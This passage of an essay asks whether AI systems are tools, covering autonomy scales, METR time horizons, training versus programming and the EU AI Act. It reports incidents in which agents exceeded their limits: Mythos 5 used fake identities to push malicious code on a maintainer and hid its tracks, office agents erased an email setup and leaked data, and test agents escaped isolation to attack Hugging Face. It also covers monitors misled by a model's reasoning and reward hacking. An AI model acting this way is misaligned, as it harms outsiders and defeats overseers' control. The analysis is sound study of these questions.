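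Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio are stricter about military drones. A political leader who approved their use might be responsible for what they do, but would no longer control them if there were no way to shut them down. The contrast is sensible, but it suggests that the amount of control we demand depends on how much harm could follow. A definition of a tool that relied on control would then have to vary with the possible harm too. If a vote at the next meeting is enough to count as guidance, an employer also guides every employee whose post a board could abolish.

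A stricter requirement, that somebody must be able to step in during the work, would exclude the vulture's stone, bullets and arrows. These cannot be called back once released, yet they are among the clearest cases of objects that people and animals use on a target. With AI systems, it is also uncertain whether a person really has the power to step in. Kozlovski notes that a human supervisor may be ineffective when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise deny that someone has meaningful control merely by being present, for instance if their job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

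If a tool needs a person to guide it while it works, a coding agent might be a tool while a programmer reads each command and stop being one when the programmer stops reading. That is acceptable if being a tool is a role, since roles can change quickly, but it would be a strange way to divide devices into kinds.

The last option is to require that a tool's user can foresee the result. The Broadcast Bridge's *Is AI "Just A Tool"?* gives unpredictability as a reason to hesitate before calling AI a tool. It means new abilities that surprise everybody, not the unpredictability of an old car on a cold morning. The article grants that AI can still be used as a tool, for example to repair damaged audio, and that the answer depends on how one defines a tool. Dron applies a similar test to search. He is willing to call a file search on his own computer a tool, because its results should be entirely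 determinate, but not Google's search engine, which acts independently and may return whatever benefits Google.

Read strictly, the requirement that the user foresee the result excludes too much. The gorilla that tested the depth of a pool with a stick did so because it didn't know how deep the water was, and people use calculators and metal detectors to find out things they don't know. A looser version would require the user to foresee only the kind of result, such as a number or a bleep. A chatbot that translates letters would then pass easily, but so would a reliable gardener. This version could still exclude a system that regularly surprised its users, but that would depend on what they knew, so the same system might be a tool for one person and not for another. Kozlovski finds a similar vagueness in the tracing condition, which doesn't specify whether someone must know only how a system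 typically behaves or must have expert knowledge of its inner logic.

### Tools that need no guidance

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), Frank Fagan, a professor at South Texas College of Law Houston, defines an autonomous tool as a device that people originally created and that does useful work with nobody overseeing it. This reverses the guidance definition by making the absence of oversight part of what defines one class of tools. Fagan treats machines and algorithms as types of tool from the start, so the phrase "autonomous tool" is not contradictory.

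Fagan explains the definition with a honeybee. A wild bee pollinates flowers and makes honey without supervision, but it is not an autonomous tool because humans did not create it. Once a beekeeper puts the bee to work, it becomes a tool, but still not an autonomous one, because beekeeping requires oversight. The example is less clear than Fagan suggests, because a beekeeper looks after the hive but doesn't follow each bee to the flowers. Whether the bee works under oversight therefore depends on which part of its work we consider. The same is true of a coding agent whose user checks the finished repair but not the commands that produced it.

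Fagan wants to work out who should own such devices. A vending machine sells drinks by itself, but somebody has to refill it. An automated newsletter can run without even that much help. Software collects stories from the web, sorts them by topic and emails them to subscribers, and could also take the payments. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter could keep running, but the tax authorities would have nobody to bill.

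In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen raised the harder case of AI agents that could create further agents without any human directing them to. Cowen suggested that nobody would own the new agents, since the original agents' owners had given no explicit instructions to create them. Fagan replies that the chain of creation always leads back to people, because "algorithms do not spontaneously appear". He would apply this even to an algorithm that another algorithm created a hundred years after a company made the original, if the company still existed and the connection was traceable.

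This definition suits a lawyer who needs to find an owner, but Fagan stipulates it for the article and does not argue that it captures what people ordinarily mean by "tool". It excludes the gardener only because a gardener is not a "device", which restates the simple repair. But it does expose a weakness in the guidance definition. Fagan observes that nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator's sums by hand. People stopped checking because calculators were reliable, and it would be odd if a device were no longer a tool once it was good enough to leave alone.

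The guidance definition is more helpful for identifying where particular actions come from. Fagan describes early AI agents from 2023 that could take the request "plan a birthday party" and choose a theme, draw up a guest list and shop for gifts. The user gave a goal but no explicit instruction to buy any particular gift, and the designer may not have given one either. By contrast, an engineer specified each step of the washing machine's cycle in advance, and the maker of a trap settled the one thing it does. A user who cares which gifts the agent buys has to say so beforehand, limit what it can spend, or check the basket before it pays.

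## How much guidance do current AI systems receive?

People nearly always set an AI agent's goal, and sometimes they do little else. In 2026, for example, people obtained some new mathematical results from a single prompt. Supervision varies most. A programmer may read every command before the agent runs it, or start the agent and leave it unattended.

### Two scales of autonomy

Feng and colleagues rank agents on five levels, according to the role that the design leaves for the user.

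| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, and can pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on important actions and clears obstacles |
| 5 | Observer | Reads a log of what the agent does, and can switch it off |

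In their example of research on the American economy, the user of a level 2 agent edits its plan, leaves the reading to the agent and analyses the data personally. If the agent can't get past a paywall, the user decides whether to pursue the article. A level 4 agent shows the user its plan without inviting comments, then interrupts only when it needs something like a password or approval of the report's format. At level 5, the user can only read the agent's log or switch it off before receiving the finished report.

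The user sets the goal at all five levels. At level 5, the user can supervise the agent only with an off-switch, but in practice supervision may become that weak at a lower level. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and agree to everything, and an approver who does that supervises no more than an observer does. A high level of autonomy doesn't mean that an agent is good at much. An agent that can only use a calculator is highly autonomous if it does sums in the background all day with nobody watching.

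Reuth Mirsky of Tufts University proposed a different scale in 2025, with six levels from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy). *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an L2 agent as one that can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself, and an L3 agent as one that can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person before anything goes wrong.

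The levels on the two scales don't correspond. A developer can move an agent from Feng and colleagues' level 4 to level 5 by removing the approval button, but that won't give the agent the ability that Mirsky's L3 requires. An agent could therefore be at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale but L2 on Mirsky's. That would be a bad combination, because the agent could not reliably tell when it needed correcting and nobody could correct it.

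### How long a task can an agent complete?

Feng and colleagues complain that the usual tests of agents measure whether they finish a task, not how much help they need. They suggest running an agent without help, then adding approvals, then advice, until it reaches a pass mark. Its level would depend on the least help it needed to pass.

The best-known measurements are the "time horizons" reported by METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated rate of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection, run the agent on the tasks, and fit a curve that predicts its probability of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which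 the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that each model attempts each task about eight times and that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time.

The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + e^(b ln t − a)), where t is the human time and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the results. The probability p is 50% when ln t = a/b and 80% when ln t = (a − ln 4)/b, so the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/b). If b were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours. The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone, though the agent would still fail one task in five of that length.

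The estimates are rough, especially for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In March, METR (2026) noted that no task was over 30 hours long and that the margin of error was often a factor of two in both directions. The estimates also depend on the curve fitted to the results. Results on very easy tasks tend to flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also warned that this collection could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

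In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. In the original measurements, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

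### Why a long task is not an unsupervised one

An eight-hour time horizon refers to how long a human expert would take to do a task, not how long an agent can work alone. The agent may need much more time or much less, and a programmer could approve every command it runs during the task. An agent that answers routine email can work all night without supervision, although each reply would take a person a few minutes at most.

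The success rate is another reason not to equate the two. At the 50% horizon, half the attempts fail, and someone has to find out which ones. That is easy when a program can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. A program can't check a report on the American economy in the same way, so a person has to read it, and may need to know nearly as much as the person who would otherwise have written it.

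Counting the hours people put in gives a better idea of what they still contribute. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. The newer model thus saved nearly half of the human working time, but the task still took hours of human attention.

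Other results from late 2026 also suggest that people cannot yet leave most work entirely to AI systems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

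### The AI Security Institute's test

These figures don't show what an agent does when it has a goal and nobody is watching. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found out by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the goal was to retrieve a protected piece of data called a flag. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download software, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

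AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code is public and to which outsiders can propose changes. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

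Of the four forms of guidance, only the goal was fully present. Nobody handled the agent or instructed it at each step. AISI had not told it to deceive anyone. It had also not told it to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave acceptably. The only supervision was the ability to stop the runs. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

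In a number of runs, the prompt also mistakenly implied that nobody could solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. That can't fully explain why agents went beyond the scope, because in other runs an agent did so even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI's researchers later replayed the most serious run in an offline simulation to see what would have changed the agent's behaviour (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a shorter summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person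 with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns.

Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. When they added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", the attack continued in three of 25 runs.

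An explicit prohibition therefore worked most of the time, but facts that made the same prohibition obvious did not work at all. This is a problem for anyone who gives an agent a goal and relies on it to work out the limits, since a prohibition helps only if somebody has thought of the action beforehand. However, a user would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where it might work better than in a summary of earlier work.

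In the text it produced while working, Mythos 5 often justified the attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated. The most common invalid reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. It took this as a sign that an AI system was posing as the maintainer, but many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured carrying on. They suspect that training had rewarded reasoning that helped the model finish its tasks, but they could not confirm this without access to the training process.

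They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or fewer. Anthropic's newer models may have had low figures because they suspected that their conduct was being tested, rather than because they had improved. They were much more likely to suspect this than Mythos 5, which considered it in only 2% of runs. The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be too high, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

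### Agents with owners

Shapira and colleagues studied agents doing office work, a more ordinary setting than a hacking exercise with the safety filters off. Six agents, including Ash and Jarvis, ran day and night, each on its own virtual machine with long-term memory and access to email and a group chat. Each had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own standing instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

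People guided these agents more than "day and night" suggests. The software prompted each agent every half-hour to check whether anything needed attention, and agents could also schedule jobs for later. These features allowed an agent to work through a plan by itself, but agents very rarely used them that way. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may have contributed, though the pattern continued after an update. People also started most of the actions and often had to help agents that got stuck. There were exceptions, such as an agent that set up an email service by itself over several hours.

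The best-documented failure involved Ash and a researcher who was not its owner. She told Ash a fictional password in confidence, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash could not delete individual emails, so it looked for alternatives and said it could reset its whole email account. She approved this twice. Ash then erased its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Nobody had consulted the owner, who had to reinstall everything.

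A person came close to explicitly instructing this reset. She set the goal of deleting the email and approved the particular action, but she had no authority over the account. Nobody operated the agent directly. The owner could have stepped in but did not know there was anything to stop, so the supervision that mattered was missing. Counting the forms of guidance a system receives would not show that the guidance came from the wrong person.

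Several other failures followed the same pattern. Another researcher falsely claimed to be in a hurry and got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Jarvis refused to give out a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but revealed it, along with bank and medical details, when he asked for the whole email. Nobody had specifically told Jarvis to disclose these details, but it carried out the request without checking the consequences. Shapira and colleagues documented eleven cases, including agents stuck in wasteful loops and a researcher who impersonated an owner. They also report failed attempts, such as a request for help in faking the sender of an email. They were looking for weaknesses, so the cases are little guide to how often agents fail in normal use.

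They place the agents at Mirsky's L2, because the agents could send email or manage files by themselves but could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners. On Feng and colleagues' scale, Ash probably belongs nearer level 4, since it was supposed to answer routine email alone and refer doubtful cases to its owner. The two ratings differ because the design relied on the agent to know when to ask, which it could not do reliably, and this was the problem in the email case.

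### Can people still choose the task and stop the run?

Someone who regards AI systems as tools can reply that people were in charge in both cases. AISI chose the challenge, connected the agents to the internet and ended the runs. The owners in the other study set up their agents and gave them access to email. These facts are a good reason to hold people and institutions responsible for what happened. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour.

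AISI chose the task but not the agents' actions. Nobody there picked the open-source project or decided to invent fake identities. An employer has the same powers over a hired gardener as AISI had over the agents, so those powers don't by themselves make the agents tools.

Deciding what an agent can access gives people more control over it, since an agent without an internet connection cannot contact a stranger. This works only as well as people can predict how the agent will use the access they grant. AISI gave the agents an internet connection so that they could download software, but the same connection let them reach the maintainer. AISI is now building narrower controls. In four earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated, its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then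 searched a large set of transcripts, using Claude to review 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other incident as serious. Such actions therefore seem to be rare, at least among the transcripts it searched.

Being able to stop a run helps only if someone notices the problem in time. AISI took an hour to stop its run after the alarm went off, but the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier. Automatic monitors can help, though Järviniemi and colleagues warn that an agent's bad reasoning can mislead monitors too. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the problem, because the model's stated reasons made its actions look acceptable.

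In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. The figure relies on classifications by two language models, and it doesn't show that people usually fail to stop AI systems, because a collection of harms probably leaves out systems that somebody stopped before they did any damage. For agents, Perez found that people mainly lacked the technical ability to stop them, more than the legal authority.

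Perez also describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

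## Does it matter that AI systems are trained rather than programmed?

Nobody programmed the agents in AISI's exercise to invent fake identities and press a stranger into approving malicious code. Yet people still say, often to reassure somebody, that a computer only does what a person programmed it to do, so it must be a tool like any other. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace said much the same in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine, which would have taken its orders from punched cards, could not come up with anything new by itself, but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

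Lovelace was warning readers against exaggerated ideas of a new machine, though she also thought that people who overrate something new tend to undervalue it later. She didn't claim that anyone would know the engine's results in advance. In her main example, she worked out that 25 operation cards, used repeatedly, would be enough to compute as many of the series called the Bernoulli numbers as anyone wanted. Somebody had to know how to order the calculation, but could do so without knowing the numbers it would produce.

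The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) took up Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he asked whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He pointed out that she had no evidence that machines could learn, but that this didn't show they couldn't. Babbage's engine might even have been able to learn without either of them realising. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, the engine could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that learns.

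Turing also answered a variant of the remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the variant rested on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to make, which is to assume that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He had set up a small program on the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

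This shows that people can write a program without being able to foresee its results, but it doesn't refute Lovelace's own point, because Turing did know how to order the machine to do what it did. His proposal for a learning machine is a more serious challenge. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might produce a program that could pass for a person. To find a quicker method, he suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. A punishment signal would make whatever the machine had just done less likely to happen again, and a reward would make it more likely. Turing taught one such machine a few things, but thought his teaching too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

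Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Someone who uses a computer for a calculation, by contrast, wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought this difference made Lovelace's view, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, appear "strange".

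### One converter, written and trained

A program that converts miles to kilometres illustrates the difference between programming and training. A programmer who knows that a mile is about 1.6 kilometres can write the rule for the task as a single instruction, which multiplies the number of miles by 1.6.

To make a trained version, the programmer writes "multiply the number of miles by *w*" and leaves the weight *w*, which starts at 0, to be set by training. The programmer supplies three examples, each pairing a distance in miles with the same distance in kilometres: (1, 1.6), (2, 3.2) and (3, 4.8). The programmer also chooses a measure of error, usually the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the converter's outputs and the right answers. While the weight is 0, every output is 0, so the error is (1.6² + 3.2² + 4.8²) / 3, or about 11.9.

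The training program then uses gradient descent. It calculates the slope of the error, which is how steeply the error would rise or fall if the weight *w* increased slightly, and moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. If *x* is a distance in miles and *y* the right answer in kilometres, the slope is the average of 2*x*(*wx* − *y*) over the examples. At the start, when *w* is 0, the slope is about −14.9, and the minus sign means that a higher weight would give a smaller error. The program multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from the weight, which gives 0 + 0.05 × 14.9, or about 0.75. It then repeats the calculation with the new weight.

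| Steps taken | Weight | Mean squared error | Output for 10 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.9 | 0 km |
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.4 | 7.5 km |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.97 | 11.4 km |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.27 | 13.6 km |
| 10 | 1.60 | 0.00004 | 16.0 km |

The programmer never states the conversion factor and does not need to know it, since the examples could have come from road signs that give distances in both units. Nothing in the training program is specific to miles. Given the pairs (1, 2.54), (2, 5.08) and (3, 7.62), the same program would produce a converter from inches to centimetres.

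Mistakes also have different causes in the two versions. Suppose someone miscopies the last of the original example pairs as (3, 8.4). The weight then settles at about 2.37, and the converter is wrong for every distance, including the two it had correct examples for. A programmer who read through the instructions would find no mistake in them.

### What people write in a large model

A large language model differs from the converter mainly in size, but the size greatly affects what people can know about it.

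| Part | Who or what settles it | Converter | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, the layout of the calculation | People | One multiplication | Many layers of multiplications and other operations |
| Training objective | People | A small squared error | Good predictions of the next piece of text, then high scores on answers and tasks |
| Data | People choose it | Three pairs of numbers | An enormous quantity of text, most of it by people who had other purposes |
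| Weights | Training | One number | Often many billions of numbers |
| Behaviour | The weights and the input together | Anyone can work it out from the weight | People learn about it largely through testing |

Training is useful because people can often judge examples of something without being able to state a rule for it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a spam filter. People label a collection of emails as "spam" or "not spam", and training adjusts the filter until it can sort new emails too. The people who label the emails may never say what makes an email spam.

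Chatbot users do give something like orders in their prompts, as Turing also expected. He thought a teacher could use rewards and punishments to get a machine to obey orders in some language, then do much of the remaining teaching through those orders. But a prompt does not control a model as a program controls a computer. In AISI's replays, an explicit prohibition did not always stop Mythos 5's attack. A computer that reaches a stop instruction in its program will stop every time, unless the hardware is faulty.

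### How European law draws the line

European Union lawmakers needed a distinction of this kind to keep their AI Act of 2024 from covering ordinary software such as spreadsheets. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to work with some degree of autonomy, that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The system may adapt after it goes into use but doesn't have to, so a model whose weights are fixed after training can still qualify.

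The lawmakers wrote in *Recital 12*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it changed or added other definitions in Article 3 but left the definition of an AI system unchanged.

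Under this wording, the written converter is not an AI system, because a person supplied its only rule. One would expect the trained converter to qualify. But the same recital does not exclude every system with rules written by people. It counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI techniques, and these draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The Commission's example is an early expert system for medical diagnosis. Its makers encoded the knowledge of a range of doctors, and the system applied it to a patient's symptoms.

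The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, also describe systems that the definition excludes. Whether a system was trained or programmed doesn't neatly separate these from two that the definition includes.

| System | Main source of its rules | AI system, according to the Commission? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Data | Yes |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | People | Yes |
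| Database search for last month's buyers of a product | People | No |
| Chess program using minimax search | People | No |
| Forecast that uses last week's average temperature | People | No |
| Learned model that speeds up a physics-based simulation | Data | No |

Minimax is a way for a program to choose a move by looking ahead, on the assumption that its opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program. The program scores the positions it reaches with a formula, such as one that counts the pieces. The Commission excludes minimax because it applies predefined rules and needs no prior learning from data. That reason is sensible, but it also seems to exclude the medical expert system.

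The Commission gives a different reason for leaving out some systems that do learn from data. It says that linear and logistic regression, two standard methods of fitting a simple formula to data, do not go beyond "basic data processing" when people use them to improve or speed up mathematical optimisation. It suggests that many years of established use is one sign of this. But such a system still gets its rules from data, however long people have used it.

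The trained converter is a linear regression with a single weight, so it might well fall outside the definition along with the written one. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reads the exclusion more narrowly, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that regression is excluded only where it serves mathematical optimisation. Even on that reading, the converter could fall under another exclusion, for systems whose performance a basic statistical learning rule can match.

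Lawyers have found the examples hard to follow too. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary on the draft version, finds no obvious logic in them and argues that they magnify the contradictions in the recital. In *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, the law firm Linklaters objects to the Commission's contrast between autonomous and manually controlled systems, because most computer programs, including word processors, run automatically once written.

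Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. A Bulgarian case reached the court in January 2026, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). The question is whether a "high-risk AI system" can include software that automatically simulates a road accident from data an expert has entered.

These difficulties do not make the Act unworkable, because its obligations fall on a small minority of AI systems and most borderline cases will have no practical consequences. But the lawmakers began by contrasting rules written by people with rules learned by systems, and to apply that contrast the Commission had to include some systems of the first kind and exclude some of the second. The definition also does not separate AI systems from tools, since a spam filter is an AI system under the Act and its owner still uses it to keep an inbox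 clear.

### Grown rather than made

Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks training makes a much bigger difference. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech to a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) complained that some people were spending heavily to persuade the public that AI is "just a tool". He told his audience that they were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

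Clark's main reason is that an AI system is "more akin to something grown than something made". Developers set up the right initial conditions, and the result is more complex than anything they could have designed. They then have to run tests to find out what it can do. Clark compared the situation to a hammer factory where a hammer comes off the line and remarks that it is a hammer. He was referring to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown more signs of situational awareness in tests. Situational awareness roughly means acting as if it knows what it is and what is happening to it. Clark said that his argument did not depend on whether the awareness was real. He was frightened that something so complicated was going on inside the system that nobody could fully explain or predict it.

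Clark also described an experiment from 2016, when he was at OpenAI. Researchers trained an agent to get a high score in a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, the agent found a barrel that gave points, drove through it, turned hard, bounced off some walls, caught fire and came back to hit the barrel again, repeating this indefinitely. Clark sees no real difference between that boat and a language model whose training rewards something that only roughly corresponds to helpfulness.

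The boat example supports the claim that people had not designed the behaviour. They had written the reward and the agent pursued it successfully, so in one sense it did what they had told it to do. But they had neither specified nor expected the route it took. If an ordinary program did something so odd, a programmer could look for the instruction responsible. Here the obvious thing to change was the reward, and nobody could have been sure what the boat would do next until they had trained it again.

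Clark's claim about prediction is less convincing as a contrast with ordinary machines. Users of Turing's Manchester program couldn't predict its replies, even though he wrote every instruction, while the trained converter is very predictable. With a large trained model, people can't read the rules beforehand and work out what follows. They have to rely on tests, which directly cover only the situations somebody thought to try.

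Calling an AI system a "creature" also goes beyond what the evidence about training can support. Something that nobody designed in detail may be mysterious, but it could still be a machine. Clark himself calls Sonnet 4.5 a tool when he says that it sometimes seems to act as if it knows it is one. He may have said this for effect, but the sentence makes sense.

### Isn't a trained model still a program?

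The obvious objection is that a computer running a trained model is still carrying out a program. It multiplies and adds in an order that people specified. Chatbots often choose the next piece of text partly at random, but a program generates the random numbers too. With enough time and paper, a person could do the same arithmetic by hand, like the human computers Turing used to explain digital machines. A language model therefore seems to be as programmed as a washing machine.

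The facts in this objection are correct, but the instructions it refers to are for arithmetic. "Multiply the number of miles by *w*" does not tell anyone how to convert miles until they know the value of *w*. A language model runs the same sequence of operations whether the user wants a letter translated into French or a recipe for soup, and no line of the code for those operations contains a rule of French grammar. A washing machine's program does contain the rules of its task, such as when to fill the drum and how long to spin.

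Turing had answered a version of this objection. He thought some readers would find a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation ought to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so could never change. He agreed that those rules don't change, but said that learning alters other rules, which are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and hold only for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it contains a fixed procedure for amending the rest. In an AI system, the instructions for training and arithmetic stay the same while the weights change.

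Fazi (2018), in *Can a machine think (anything new)?*, asks whether novelty in computing might come from following mechanical rules rather than breaking them. People who press the objection often assume that a machine which only follows rules cannot produce anything new. One of Fazi's examples is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating 200 million positions a second. It did what its builders meant it to do, but they could not have worked out its moves themselves at the board. This weakens Harari's argument as well as the objection, because he counts chess programs as agents partly for their new strategies, and a program can find those without having learned anything.

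One weakness of the distinction between training and programming is that it describes how a system came about. After enough steps, the trained converter multiplies by 1.6, exactly as the written one does, and nobody could tell them apart by looking only at the finished instruction. If a typist copied out all the weights of a language model by hand, a person would have typed every character of the resulting program, and it would behave just like the original. But we would hardly say that the typist had specified its behaviour, because the typist would have no idea what the numbers did.

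So it matters less who or what produced the numbers than whether anyone understands what they will make the system do. People can understand a system more or less well, and whether it was trained is only a rough guide to how well they do. Anyone can understand the trained converter. A very large program that hundreds of people have patched over thirty years may behave in ways that nobody now working on it could explain, although people wrote every line. If researchers learned to read a language model's weights as easily as we read the 1.6, the model would still be a trained one, but Clark would have much less reason to call it mysterious.

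### A hammer has no program

A tool does not have to be programmed. A hammer has no program, and the stone that a vulture drops on an egg doesn't even have a maker. Biologists have put many conditions into their definitions of tool use, but the definitions discussed earlier do not require anyone to have specified the object's behaviour in advance. The argument that AI systems cannot be tools because nobody programmed their behaviour wrongly assumes that tools do only what somebody programmed them to do.

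A toolmaker chooses the weight of a hammer's head and the length of its handle, but how the hammer behaves also depends on properties of steel and wood that nobody specified. This is a problem for a more careful version of the claim, that a tool has no behaviour beyond what its maker specified. The guide dog is a harder case for this version because it learned its work through training, but Alcock and Dron exclude it for other reasons.

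Having a program is, if anything, a reason not to call something a tool in the narrower senses. Mumford and Dron put the washing machine in a different category from the hammer because its program lets it do the washing by itself. The word "pre-programmed" helps to distinguish one sort of automatic machine from another, as in Harari's coffee machine example. Both sorts can be tools in the broadest sense, because people use both to get things done.

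Training makes more difference to how people can check a system before they rely on it. They can check the converter by looking up the length of a mile and comparing it with the weight. To check a chatbot's translation, they have to ask somebody who reads both languages, and a good translation of one letter doesn't guarantee a good translation of the next. AISI had the same problem with conduct. It relied on training to keep its agents away from outsiders, and no program contained a line it could have checked to make sure they would stay away.

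## Are AI systems self-organising, and can a self-organising thing be a tool?

Clark's remark that AI systems are grown rather than made suggests another reason to think they aren't tools. A smith gives a hammer its shape, but an oak tree forms itself out of water, air and soil. If an AI system also forms itself, perhaps it is more like an oak than a hammer.

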